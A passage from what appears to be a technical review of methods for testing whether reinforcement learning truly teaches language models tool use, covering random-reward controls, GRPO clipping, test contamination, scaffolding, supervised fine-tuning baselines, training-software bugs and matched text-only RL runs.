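The table suggests why other model families responded differently. Writing code more often helps the two Qwen2.5-Math models because they do better with it. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT also write a lot of code but do worse with it, and the Llama model never writes it under the usual prompt. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random rewards left the Llama and OLMo2 models about the same or made them worse.

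The Python prompt made three of these models perform worse, so a control should include more than an instruction to use the tool. However, these models had to predict their programs' output and might have done better with a real interpreter.

### How a random reward can favor likely actions

GRPO compares each reward with its group's average, so random rewards should raise the probability of any response as often as they lower it. Most rewarded responses may be correct, but most penalized ones will be too, so the rewards don't favor correct responses on average.

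Shao and colleagues suspect a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In their runs, an update stopped raising a token's probability once this ratio passed 1.2, and stopped lowering it once the ratio fell below 0.8. Between these limits, random increases and decreases cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the decreases remain, and below 0.8 only the increases, so clipping moves the token's probability back toward its old value.

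Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only pull it back up. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Likely tokens therefore tend to gain probability, and a model that already tends to begin a Python program will do so more often. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the increase in code and the reliable gain in accuracy disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance.

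Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), tested GRPO itself. With random rewards, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more closely, left performance flat with random rewards and improved it only when the rewards were for correct answers. They also gave GRPO a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. Since this test involved no language model, the bias can't come entirely from Qwen's training data.

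Researchers disagree about how much clipping explains the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues make it their main explanation in their February 2026 revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a bound on its effect and conclude that it is too small to act as a learning signal. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

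That account can't explain a newer experiment on two training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained each checkpoint 16 times on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so some other difference between the checkpoints must matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes the question as open.

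### Leaked test problems or existing skill

Another explanation for the gains is that Qwen models saw the test problems during pretraining, and that RL makes them recall the answers more often. *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested this by showing models the first 60% of a problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH500 problems, but for none in Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical symbols. The same paper compared correct and random rewards on both:

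| Model | Test set | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

Random rewards produced about half the gain of correct ones on Operation, where the test found no leak, and they helped Llama there too. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that the model's existing ability at the task, measured by pass@k, is what matters. This fits most of the table, but Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 9 points on SynLogic despite being classed as weak at it.

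Correct rewards did better than random ones in every row, and on Logic only correct rewards helped. The gains from random rewards therefore show that researchers need to subtract whatever the training procedure would have produced anyway, not that correct rewards teach nothing.

### Random rewards as an extra control

A behavior can become more common during training even when the reward is uninformative, so a random-reward run is a useful addition to the prompted control. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic controls. For tool use, researchers would keep the starting checkpoint, tool, prompts and number of updates the same, replace the correctness reward with a coin flip, and measure the behavior in both runs. If tool calls or repairs became equally common in both, the increase could be explained without the reward for correct answers.

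Researchers also need to decide whether to keep any other selection in the training procedure. A bonus for calling the tool is an informative reward, and so is a filter that discards rollouts without a complete code block. If researchers keep these and randomize only the correctness reward, they can see how much of the rise in tool use the bonus or filter produces alone. If they remove these too, they can see the drift that comes from the algorithm.

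One random run is not enough because results can vary widely between runs. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run on the earlier checkpoint's responses, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Sixteen runs take a lot of compute, since one of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, and tool calls would add to that. Repeating the main experiment with an algorithm such as RLOO, which should not drift on average, would take less compute.

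The prompt matters in these runs too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, a checkpoint that began at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Changing the prompt between the random-reward run and the main run could therefore create a difference unrelated to the reward.

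A flat random run would show that the increase depended on the reward, but not that the behavior was new.

### When the starting model rarely calls the tool

RL may also fail to increase tool use. In *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 base model with RL alone and let it decide when to run code. The model's accuracy improved, but it ran code in fewer than 5% of cases. They conclude that learning tool use from scratch through RL is inherently inefficient.

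Other results for related models suggest a narrower conclusion. In the *ToRL* run, where the prompt asked for programs, code was already common before RL. Shao and colleagues found Python in 92.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses. The results differ partly because Shao and colleagues looked for the word "python", while Wang and colleagues counted code invocations. But a model that rarely runs code under one prompt may run it often under another, which would give RL more calls to reinforce.

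Wang and colleagues' own method, AutoCode, starts by solving this problem with a prompt. For each training problem, they sampled eight ordinary solutions and eight that began with a suggestion to consider whether Python could help. They then trained the model on a selection that favored whichever approach worked better. After this initial training, the model also began to call the interpreter partway through its reasoning, which they describe as emergent. The prompt had already supplied the first examples of code, so a claim about this later behavior needs a control with the same prompt.

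Their results also show why a control should test the model both with an explicit instruction to use the tool and with a free choice. DeepseekMath-Instruct-7B scored 11.5 points lower when it chose between code and prose than when the prompt told it to write code. The AutoCode model based on Qwen2.5 scored 7% higher when it chose for itself, and it picked the better approach 89.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training improved the choice of when to use code. The headline result, a rise from 60.4% to 71.4% on MATH500, is harder to interpret because the baseline did not use code.

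### What scaffolding adds to current models

How well a model uses tools depends on the rest of its setup as well as the prompt. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold for answering questions about images and tested it on eight models without changing their weights. The scaffold gives a model tools for finding objects, reading text, estimating depth, searching the web and running code. The models' average scores over 22 benchmarks were 9.7 to 12.6 points higher with the scaffold than without tools. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, rose from 60.3% to 70.2%.

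Whether tools helped depended on the scaffold. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, averaged 45.8% without tools, 43.8% with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 56.5% with OpenVLHarness. A researcher who used Codex for the prompted control would have concluded that Luna could not benefit from tools on these tasks. Without tools, Luna reached only 48.0% even at its highest reasoning effort setting.

Zhou and colleagues added the parts of the scaffold one at a time for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model:

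| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 |
| Basic access to the tools | 40.8 |
| Full tool descriptions and readable outputs | 44.2 |
| Text record of earlier results | 44.9 |
| Earlier images available for reuse | 47.1 |

Basic tool access provided less than 4 of the 10 points. The largest later gains came from presenting tool outputs in a form the model could interpret and letting it reuse images from earlier calls. A control with the right tools but poor descriptions and outputs would miss these gains.

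The scaffold can also reverse a comparison with trained models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, averaged 33.5% with OpenVLHarness. Three versions that other teams had trained to use tools averaged between 25.0% and 28.0%. Given the range of gains that Zhou and colleagues report, the untrained model must have scored between about 21% and 24% without tools, so all three trained versions would beat it in that condition.

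This does not show that their training was useless, because it compares whole systems, and OpenVLHarness relies on separate models for tasks such as detecting objects. On one counting benchmark, these models helped raise Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.8% to 23.5%. Running the trained and untrained checkpoints in the same scaffold would separate the effect of training from that of better tools. The results for commercial models show what a scaffold can elicit without new training, but they don't show what a model could do before RL.

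Scaffolding also leaves some failures that training might fix. Zhou and colleagues used another model to classify 9,893 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failed attempts. On the visual search and research tasks, 49% of failures occurred mainly because the model did not make a tool call it needed. Rewriting the prompts and tool descriptions raised scores by about 4 points on two benchmarks and slightly lowered them on two others. If RL made the model call the right tool in the remaining cases, using the same scaffold and the prompt that performed best on a separate set of problems, it would be much harder to attribute the improvement to a weak baseline.

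## Supervised fine-tuning as the comparison

Even when no prompt gets an untrained model to use a tool well, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples might produce the same behavior as RL, often with less compute. However, papers use "SFT baseline" for different checkpoints, and comparing RL against each one tests a different claim.

The supervised fine-tuning baseline is usually the cold-start checkpoint, where the RL run began. Testing that checkpoint shows which behaviors the model had before RL, but not whether more supervised fine-tuning would have made the same changes as the RL run.

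To test whether the behavior depends on the reward, researchers can fine-tune a separate model from the same starting point on the same problems, using demonstrations instead of rewards. If this model shows the behavior as often as the RL model, the reward wasn't necessary. If it shows the behavior less often, the reason could be the learning signal or the quality of the demonstrations.

Researchers can also generate demonstrations from the starting checkpoint itself. They sample many rollouts, discard those with wrong answers and fine-tune the checkpoint on the rest. This method is called rejection sampling or rejection fine-tuning. It adds no expert knowledge, so it is the most direct test of whether RL only reweighted what the model could already do.

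### What the cold start had already supplied

In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report how often a model used code when RL began. Their method, CoRT, starts with solutions written by a teacher, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with access to a Python interpreter. R1 ran code on about 50% of 100 test problems. Prompting raised the share to 90% when the team began R1's reasoning with a sentence suggesting several Python calls.

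The team prepared two sets of demonstrations. For the "Prompt-Hint" set, they added only that opening sentence. For "Hint-Engineering", annotators inserted further hints by hand for 30 problems, wherever R1 started a long calculation in prose or began to recheck Python's arithmetic. The team trained 32-billion-parameter models on these sets, distilled them into two 1.5-billion-parameter models, and ran RL on the small models.

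The Hint-Engineering model already wrote code in 86% of its responses on the 2024 AIME when RL began, so RL could hardly have created this behavior. The share quickly passed 95%. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 51.2% to 56.4%, but most of that gain probably came from something other than more frequent code use.

During RL, the number of programs per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5 for the Hint-Engineering model and rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 for the Prompt-Hint model. The direction of the change depended on the demonstrations used before RL. A paper with only one of these runs might report either that RL makes models use tools more sparingly or that it makes them rely more on tools, depending on the run.

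The CoRT results table lists the small model before fine-tuning only without a tool, so there is no baseline for that model with an interpreter. The RL reward combined a reward for correct answers with a small penalty for responses in which every program failed. On the 2024 AIME, the Prompt-Hint model's accuracy peaked at 43.1% with the penalty and 37.9% without it, so the gain from RL didn't come only from the reward for correct answers.

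### Behavior before and after RL in an office agent

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, measured several behaviors before and after RL. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking for everyday office work, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The model first learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 892 successful rollouts, mostly by imitating a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, and then went through RL on 343 tasks. The team compared 100 rollouts from the SFT checkpoint with 100 from the final model on the ClawEval benchmark.

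With a scaffold called ZeroClaw, calls to the general-purpose command shell fell from 22.6% of all tool calls to 13.9%, and the model used more of the tools built for particular services. Yu and colleagues conclude that RL taught it to choose the right specialized tool.

The appendix also gives the shares for successful runs alone, which allows a rough check against the null prediction (the value to expect if RL only reweighted). In the SFT checkpoint's successful runs, shell calls made up only 13.2% of all calls, so discarding its failures would have produced a slightly larger drop than the one observed. But ideal reweighting leaves the mix of successful rollouts on each task unchanged, and after RL the shell's share of calls in successful runs fell further, to 5.6%. RL may therefore have changed how the model solved tasks as well as how often it solved them. These figures pool all the tasks,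 so a change in which tasks the model solved could also explain part of the fall.

Error recovery and self-verification both rose with Codex as the scaffold, although error recovery remained the weakest ability measured. The team defined self-verification as the share of data-changing calls after which the model read the data back. This is a good measure because it counts the behavior per opportunity.

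Error recovery is harder to interpret. Among runs with at least one failed command, it is the share in which the model still completed the task. With Codex, the model's overall success rate rose from 21.1% to 32.5%, so this share would probably have risen even if the model had handled errors no better than before. Counting how often the next command fixed the failed one would avoid the problem.

The accuracy results separate the contributions of SFT and RL more clearly:

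| ClawEval result | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three attempts, benchmark's own scaffold | 14.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Solved in at least one of three, benchmark's own scaffold | 39.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| Solved in at least one of three, Codex | 18.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |

With the benchmark's own scaffold, SFT accounted for most of the increase in tasks solved at least once, and RL mainly made success more consistent. With the Codex scaffold, RL added about as much as SFT even on that first measure. The conclusion about what RL contributes therefore depends on which scaffold is used. Three attempts at a task are also too few to show that the SFT checkpoint could not solve it.

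### When the starting model never calls the tool

A cold start matters most when the original model almost never calls the tool. In *Tool-Integrated RLOO and Pass@K*, a Stanford course project, Flores, Xiao and Xu gave a calculator to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model already had some fine-tuning on Countdown, the task of combining given numbers to reach a target. They tested on 50 problems, so each problem is worth 2 percentage points, and they trained each version once, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the ranking.

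The starting model rarely wrote the tags that call the calculator, so RL had almost no calls to reward. After SFT on correctly formatted examples, tool-use rates reached 100%. SFT therefore taught the model to call the calculator, and a later RL run could at most have taught it to use the calculator better.

Calling the calculator did not make the model better at the task. The best SFT version solved 60% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 76% for the starting model working in text alone. Another table in the same paper gives 68% for the starting model, also above the SFT version's score. The calculator can evaluate an expression, but the hard part of Countdown is finding one that reaches the target.

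RL didn't fix this. After 50 steps with bonuses for valid calls and for reaching the target, a tool-using model solved 54% of the problems within 16 attempts and had tool errors in 83 of 800 rollouts, compared with 3 of 800 for the best SFT version. When the team removed the bonuses, every call ended in an error. Their 50-step run without a tool also ended far below its starting model's performance, so the training setup was probably unstable. The project provides good evidence that RL needs some initial tool calls to reinforce, but little evidence about whether reward or imitation teaches tool use better.

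### The same problems, with solutions or with rewards

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with a separate SFT model, but on mathematics without tools. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the dataset DeepMath-103K, once with SFT and once with DAPO, an RL algorithm related to GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per question (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%), so the ranking depended on the number of attempts allowed.

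They also counted the questions that each trained model gained and lost relative to the starting model, with 256 attempts per question:

| Test | Start | SFT | DAPO | SFT: gained / lost | DAPO: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
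| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

On the 2024 AIME, SFT gained as many questions as it lost, and DAPO gained slightly more than it lost. Over the five tests in the table, SFT gained about twice as many questions as it lost, while DAPO lost more than twice as many as it gained. SFT also lost some questions, so forgetting is not unique to RL.

This comparison holds the problems and the starting model constant, but not the information in the training data. SFT needs a written solution to each problem, whereas DAPO needs only the final answer. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, the SFT model had access to methods that the DAPO model could find only by sampling. The result shows that the starting model could learn to solve more problems from this dataset than it did with DAPO, but not that imitation is a better learning signal than reward. A comparison of tool-using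 models, such as the one with the SFT arm in Zhai and colleagues' search study, would have the same ambiguity if the demonstrations came from a stronger model.

### Learning from the model's own successes

Rejection sampling removes this ambiguity, and its connection to reweighting is exact in the ideal case. Suppose that the starting checkpoint solves a problem with probability p, and that q(y) is the probability that it produces rollout y. Among its correct rollouts, y has probability

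q(y | correct) = q(y) / p

SFT on the starting model's own correct solutions makes those solutions as probable as possible. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, it ends at the starting model's distribution restricted to correct solutions. The ideal reweighting formula approaches the same distribution as the penalty for moving away from the starting model goes to zero. Training on an expert's solutions would instead pull the model towards the expert's distribution, which may contain steps the model would hardly ever take.

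Rejection sampling also resembles the start of an RL run. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the gradient of the expected reward at the starting checkpoint is

∇E[R] = p · E_correct[∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the model's probability for the rollout and E_correct is the average over correct rollouts. Apart from the factor p, this is the direction in which SFT on those rollouts would move the model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor to √(p/(1−p)) for large groups, but on average the direction for each problem stays the same. The two methods separate after the first update, because RL then samples from the changed model.

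Filtering the starting model's rollouts without training on them, as in the null prediction, shows the behavior rate to expect if the model's behavior on each problem could change independently. Training on the filtered rollouts also captures the effects of shared weights, such as code use spreading from hard problems to easy ones, so researchers won't mistake these effects for something only RL can do.

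One round of rejection sampling may still be too weak a control for a long RL run. Take the earlier example of a model that writes code in 20% of its rollouts and is correct 50% of the time with code and 10% without. Code appears in 56% of the correct rollouts. Suppose training on these raises code use to 56% but leaves both accuracies unchanged. Each round then multiplies the odds of code use by five, so a second round would raise code use to 86% and a third to 97%. Two rounds would therefore match an RL run that ended at 86%, even though that run would exceed the null prediction.

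A strong rejection-sampling control would use several rounds and draw as many rollouts in total as the RL run did. It should keep about the same number of correct rollouts for each problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data, and it should exclude tool outputs from the loss, as RL does. If RL still produces more of the behavior, the cause may be that RL penalizes failures, which rejection sampling discards, or that RL updates the model more often between samples.

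CoRT includes a rejection-sampling stage for its 32-billion-parameter model, but it isn't a clean test because the filter selected for a style of tool use as well as for correct answers. Li, Tang and colleagues sampled solutions to 820 problems from the Hint-Engineering model and kept about 800 correct ones. They also removed solutions that delayed using code or needlessly rechecked its output. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3%.

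There is no RL run at that size to compare with this result, because it would have required too much compute. The small models did undergo RL, but the results table lists no version of them trained on their own filtered rollouts. The paper is also unclear about which model the rejection-sampling stage started from. According to the main text, the team fine-tuned the original DeepSeek model on the new data, but according to the appendix, they continued from the SFT version. If the main text is correct, 77.8% and 81.3% come from two separate training runs that started from the same model, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of further training.

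### Demonstrations that spoil the control

An SFT control can fail because its demonstrations omit the behavior in question. Flores and colleagues generated their calculator examples with a program that enumerated correct expressions, so every example made one call, got the right result and gave the same expression as the final answer. No example showed a wrong result followed by a second attempt. In one failure, the calculator returned 34 when the target was 62, but the model submitted the expression anyway. Compared with this control, an RL model that tried again after such a result would appear to have developed a new behavior, although a few examples of retrying might have taught the SFT model to do the same.

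Variety in the demonstrations can matter even when the format is fixed. When the team trained on up to four different solutions to each of the same 5,000 problems, instead of one, first-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 22%. The difference is only five correct answers on 50 test problems, but it suggests how much a control's performance can depend on choices that a paper may mention only briefly.

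A control trained on very few examples may learn a style without becoming more accurate. In CoRT, training on 30 annotated examples cut the larger model's token use by about 30%, but its average accuracy was 77.8%, almost the same as the original model's 77.5% without tools. If researchers had compared an RL model with this checkpoint alone, they could have concluded that imitation doesn't improve accuracy. The Prompt-Hint model, trained on 800 examples, reached 81.8%.

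A stronger teacher causes a different problem, because it can supply the behavior that a paper later credits to RL. After training on the Prompt-Hint data, the larger CoRT model used 68.2% of its programs to verify results it had already reached in prose (a second passage in the paper gives 82.4%). For the Hint-Engineering model after rejection sampling, the share was 48.9%. Neither model had undergone RL in this project, so the difference in code use came from the fine-tuning data and procedure. Researchers planning to claim that RL taught a model to verify its work should first count how often the demonstrations include verification.

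### Faults in the training software

Software bugs can also weaken an SFT control without raising an error. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) describe two such bugs in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They found them while checking several papers' claims that "mixed-policy" methods, which combine imitation and RL in one stage, beat SFT followed by RL on mathematics without tools.

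The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) and then updates the model. When DeepSpeed kept part of this calculation in the computer's main memory, only the gradient from the first piece reached the update. If a batch was split into eight equal pieces, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect. The fault entered the code in September 2024 and also affected packages that relied on DeepSpeed.

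The other fault was that some packages computed an average loss for each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens to learn from and another has 10,000, each token in the short piece counts 100 times as much as each token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each fault, three times per setting, and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests and one of general knowledge:

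| SFT setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fault fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either fault | 53.8 |

Poor training settings similarly weakened an SFT baseline in software without the faults. One of the mixed-policy papers, on a method called SRFT, trained its SFT baseline at a tenth of the learning rate the others used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3 and raised it to 53.8 by changing the settings, which reduced SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

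With a correct SFT stage, ordinary SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy result. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was larger, at 43.7 against 21.5 on five tests. The published results come from other teams' setups, so the exact margins are uncertain, but on the Llama model correct SFT alone scored 33.9, already above the mixed-policy result. RL then started with a reward of about 60% on its training problems, whereas the two mixed-policy methods that the team reran started near zero. As with the calculator, the SFT stage gave RL successes to reinforce.

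The DeepSpeed fault was especially misleading because the teams had trained their new methods with different software, so the fault lowered only the baseline. Limozin and colleagues did not study tool use, and their results do not show that these faults affected any of the tool-use papers. But the faulty code was for fine-tuning in general, and the averaging fault matters when examples vary greatly in length, as tool-use examples often do.

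A faulty cold start could also distort a claim of emergence. If SFT only partly teaches the tool calls in the demonstrations, RL may teach the rest, and the training curve will show a large rise from step 0. Researchers can check for this by comparing the behavior rate in the demonstrations with the rate in the SFT model's own rollouts on the same problems. If 90% of the demonstrations contain a tool call but the model calls the tool in only 40% of its attempts, they should examine the SFT stage before crediting RL with closing the gap. A more thorough check is to train the same SFT model in two independent packages. Agreement between packages confirmed the repairs in Limozin and colleagues' experiments.

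Evaluation code needs similar checks. Flores and colleagues' first evaluator reused one random seed for all 16 attempts at a problem, so the attempts were identical and pass@16 always equaled pass@1. They found the bug by counting the distinct expressions among the attempts. After they corrected it, the best SFT model averaged 12.6 distinct expressions in 16 attempts.

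## Matched reinforcement learning without tools

If the text-only RL control matches the tool-using run in everything except the tool, it measures how much the model would have gained from practicing the same problems in prose. An SFT control can't measure that gain, though it can show whether imitation would have produced the behavior.

### What has to match

Both runs should start from the same weights and use the same problems, but the choice of problems can still favor one of them. If researchers keep only problems that a model often fails in prose, they leave more room for a tool to help. Some RL algorithms also discard a problem's rollouts when all of them succeed or all of them fail. The tool changes which problems this affects, so the two runs may learn from different parts of the same problem set.

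The runs should also use the same algorithm, reward, number of updates and number of rollouts per problem. Tool calls slow down each training step, so the same number of updates takes more compute with tools. Researchers can match updates to compare what the runs achieve with the same amount of training, or match compute to see which run uses the hardware more efficiently.

The token limit is easier to overlook. If tool outputs count towards a limit of 16,384 tokens, six interpreter outputs of 500 tokens each leave the model 13,384 tokens for its own text, while a text-only model has all 16,384. But a short program can replace thousands of tokens of written arithmetic. If the limit cuts off many text-only rollouts before they reach an answer, the tool will seem to improve the model's reasoning when it mainly saves space. Researchers should count tool outputs towards the limit and report how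 many rollouts reach the limit in each run.

### Dividing up the gain

Suppose that a model gets these scores, in percent:

| | Tested without the tool | Tested with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30 | 38 |
| After RL under the same condition | 45 | 60 |

The full gain, from 30 to 60, is 30 points. Access to the tool accounts for 8 of them, since the untrained model gains that much without RL. RL in general accounts for 15, since the text-only run gains that much without a tool. The remaining 7 points are the interaction, the amount by which RL and the tool together exceed the sum of their separate effects:

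(60 − 38) − (45 − 30) = 7

Only these 7 points can be specific to RL with tools. A paper that compared the trained model only with the untrained model answering in prose would attribute 30 points to RL. If it compared the two RL models, it would still report 15, because that difference includes the effect of tool access.

Even the 7 points may not come from practice with the tool. Text-only RL might make the model better at planning, and a better planner may use an interpreter more effectively. Researchers can check this by giving the text-only RL checkpoint the tool at test time, as Mai and colleagues did. If that checkpoint also scores 60, practice with the tool added nothing to the score.

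The size of the interaction also depends on how we assume the separate effects combine. If access and RL each removed a fixed fraction of the failures, the expected score would be 51.3 instead of 53, and the interaction would be 8.7. If each multiplied the odds of success, the interaction would be 6.1. The choice matters more near 100%, where adding the effects can predict scores above 100%.

The interaction is also noisy because it combines the errors of four scores. If the scores were independent, its standard error would be about 18 points with 30 problems and one attempt at each, and about 3 points with 1,000 problems. Testing every model on the same problems usually reduces this error, but chance differences between training runs increase it.

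### Two training runs and an ambiguous baseline

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B by RL twice, once with a Python interpreter and once in prose only. The runs are closely matched. Both used DAPO on the same 10,000 mathematics problems, with three passes through the data, eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens, which gives about 240,000 rollouts per run. Lin and Xu plot the accuracy of both runs on the training problems and the 2025 AIME.

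Their main evidence is a separate comparison of pass@k up to 256:

| Test | k | "Pure text" | RL with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems from a larger collection, counting only those that a program could mark reliably. The text model failed 162 of them in all 256 attempts. The tool-trained model solved about 79 of those 162, nearly half, and failed about 9 that the text model had solved. These are 15.4% and 1.8% of the whole set. On the two AIME sets, the gaps between the models at k = 256 are two and three problems.

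The "pure text" model in this comparison is probably the untrained checkpoint, not the text-only RL model. The appendix with the full figures labels it only "Pure Text", but the caption of the corresponding graph calls the tool-using model "RL trained" and the text model simply "Qwen3 8B". A later measurement supports this reading. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 64.2% and 52.1% for untrained Qwen3-8B on the same two competitions. Those scores, measured with the same token limit but a higher temperature, are within a point of the "pure text" results.

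If so, the pass@k results compare the starting checkpoint without a tool to the RL model with one. Lin and Xu contrast their curves, which never cross, with earlier findings that the starting checkpoint overtakes the RL model at large k. But in the earlier studies both models reasoned in prose, whereas here only the RL model had an interpreter. The interpreter could have kept the RL model ahead whether or not RL narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

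Lin and Xu report no results for the untrained model with the interpreter, so the effects of access and interaction can't be separated. In the invented example, this would be like knowing the scores of 30, 45 and 60 but not the 38. The 15 tool-related points could then come from access alone, interaction alone, or any mixture of the two. Bai and colleagues did sample an untrained model with an interpreter, and it outperformed their tool-trained model at large k. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the result may not hold for Qwen3-8B, but it makes access a strong candidate explanation for the 79 gained problems.

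Lin and Xu also asked whether the tool was only a better calculator. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 5, how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The tool-trained model's lead was widest on the most algorithmic problems, but it still led by about 9 points at k = 256 on problems rated 2.5 or lower. They conclude that the tool helps with abstract reasoning too. RL in general could have contributed to this lead, because the text model had probably received no RL. But text-only RL rarely raises pass@256 in the earlier studies, so the tool probably explains at least part of the lead.

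When Bai and colleagues divided problems by subject, they found that code helped considerably in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, both before and after RL, but hardly at all in geometry. Their explanation is that geometry problems require constructing the right geometric framework before any computation is useful.

### What the random-oracle proof establishes

Lin and Xu also offer a proof that tools expand what a model can do. It uses a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an unpredictable string of *m* bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Suppose solving a problem requires the oracle's output for a given input. A model connected to the oracle can retrieve the string with a query, but without the oracle each of its guesses is correct with probability 2^(−m).

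Let y be a rollout that makes the call, includes the correct string and finishes the solution. The proof assumes that the same language model produces the text in both cases, so

q_text(y) = p_tool(y) · 2^(−m)

where q_text is the rollout's probability without the oracle and p_tool its probability with it. With a 256-bit string, the factor is about 10^(−77). If the connected model produces the rollout 1% of the time, the text-only probability is about 10^(−79). Any cutoff between the two values puts the rollout within reach of one system and out of reach of the other.

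This proof does not involve training. The language model is the same on both sides, so the result already holds for a checkpoint from before RL if it makes the right call often enough. The proof is therefore about the effect of tool access, which is 8 points in the invented example. RL could still matter by making a very rare call common, but the baseline for that change would be the pre-RL model with the tool.

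This also limits the claim that tools break the "invisible leash", the support-preservation theorem of Wu and colleagues. The theorem compares a trained model with its starting point. If the starting point is the untrained model with a tool, its support already includes tool-using rollouts, so connecting the tool caused the expansion, not the RL that followed.

The other half of the proof is that the tool user can still do everything the text-only model could, since it can always choose not to call the tool. This is true if any positive probability counts. If there is a cutoff, a model can lose solutions by shifting probability toward tool calls. Suppose it writes a prose solution in 2% of its text-only rollouts, but opens with code 60% of the time once it has an interpreter. If the other 40% of rollouts keep their original proportions, the prose solution falls to 0.8%, below a cutoff of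 1%. Lin and Xu claim the full expansion only for some problems and some cutoff, so this case doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that connecting a tool can push some solutions below the cutoff.

A second theorem concerns the token limit. A loop over 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but working through every case in prose would take millions. A strategy counts as feasible if at least one rollout that carries it out has positive probability and fits within the limit, including the tool's input and output. The theorem is a good explanation of why an interpreter is useful in practice, but it again distinguishes models with a tool from models without one. Under this definition, these strategies are also feasible for the untrained model with an interpreter, because a language model gives every permitted text a positive probability.

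### Three patterns called "emergent"

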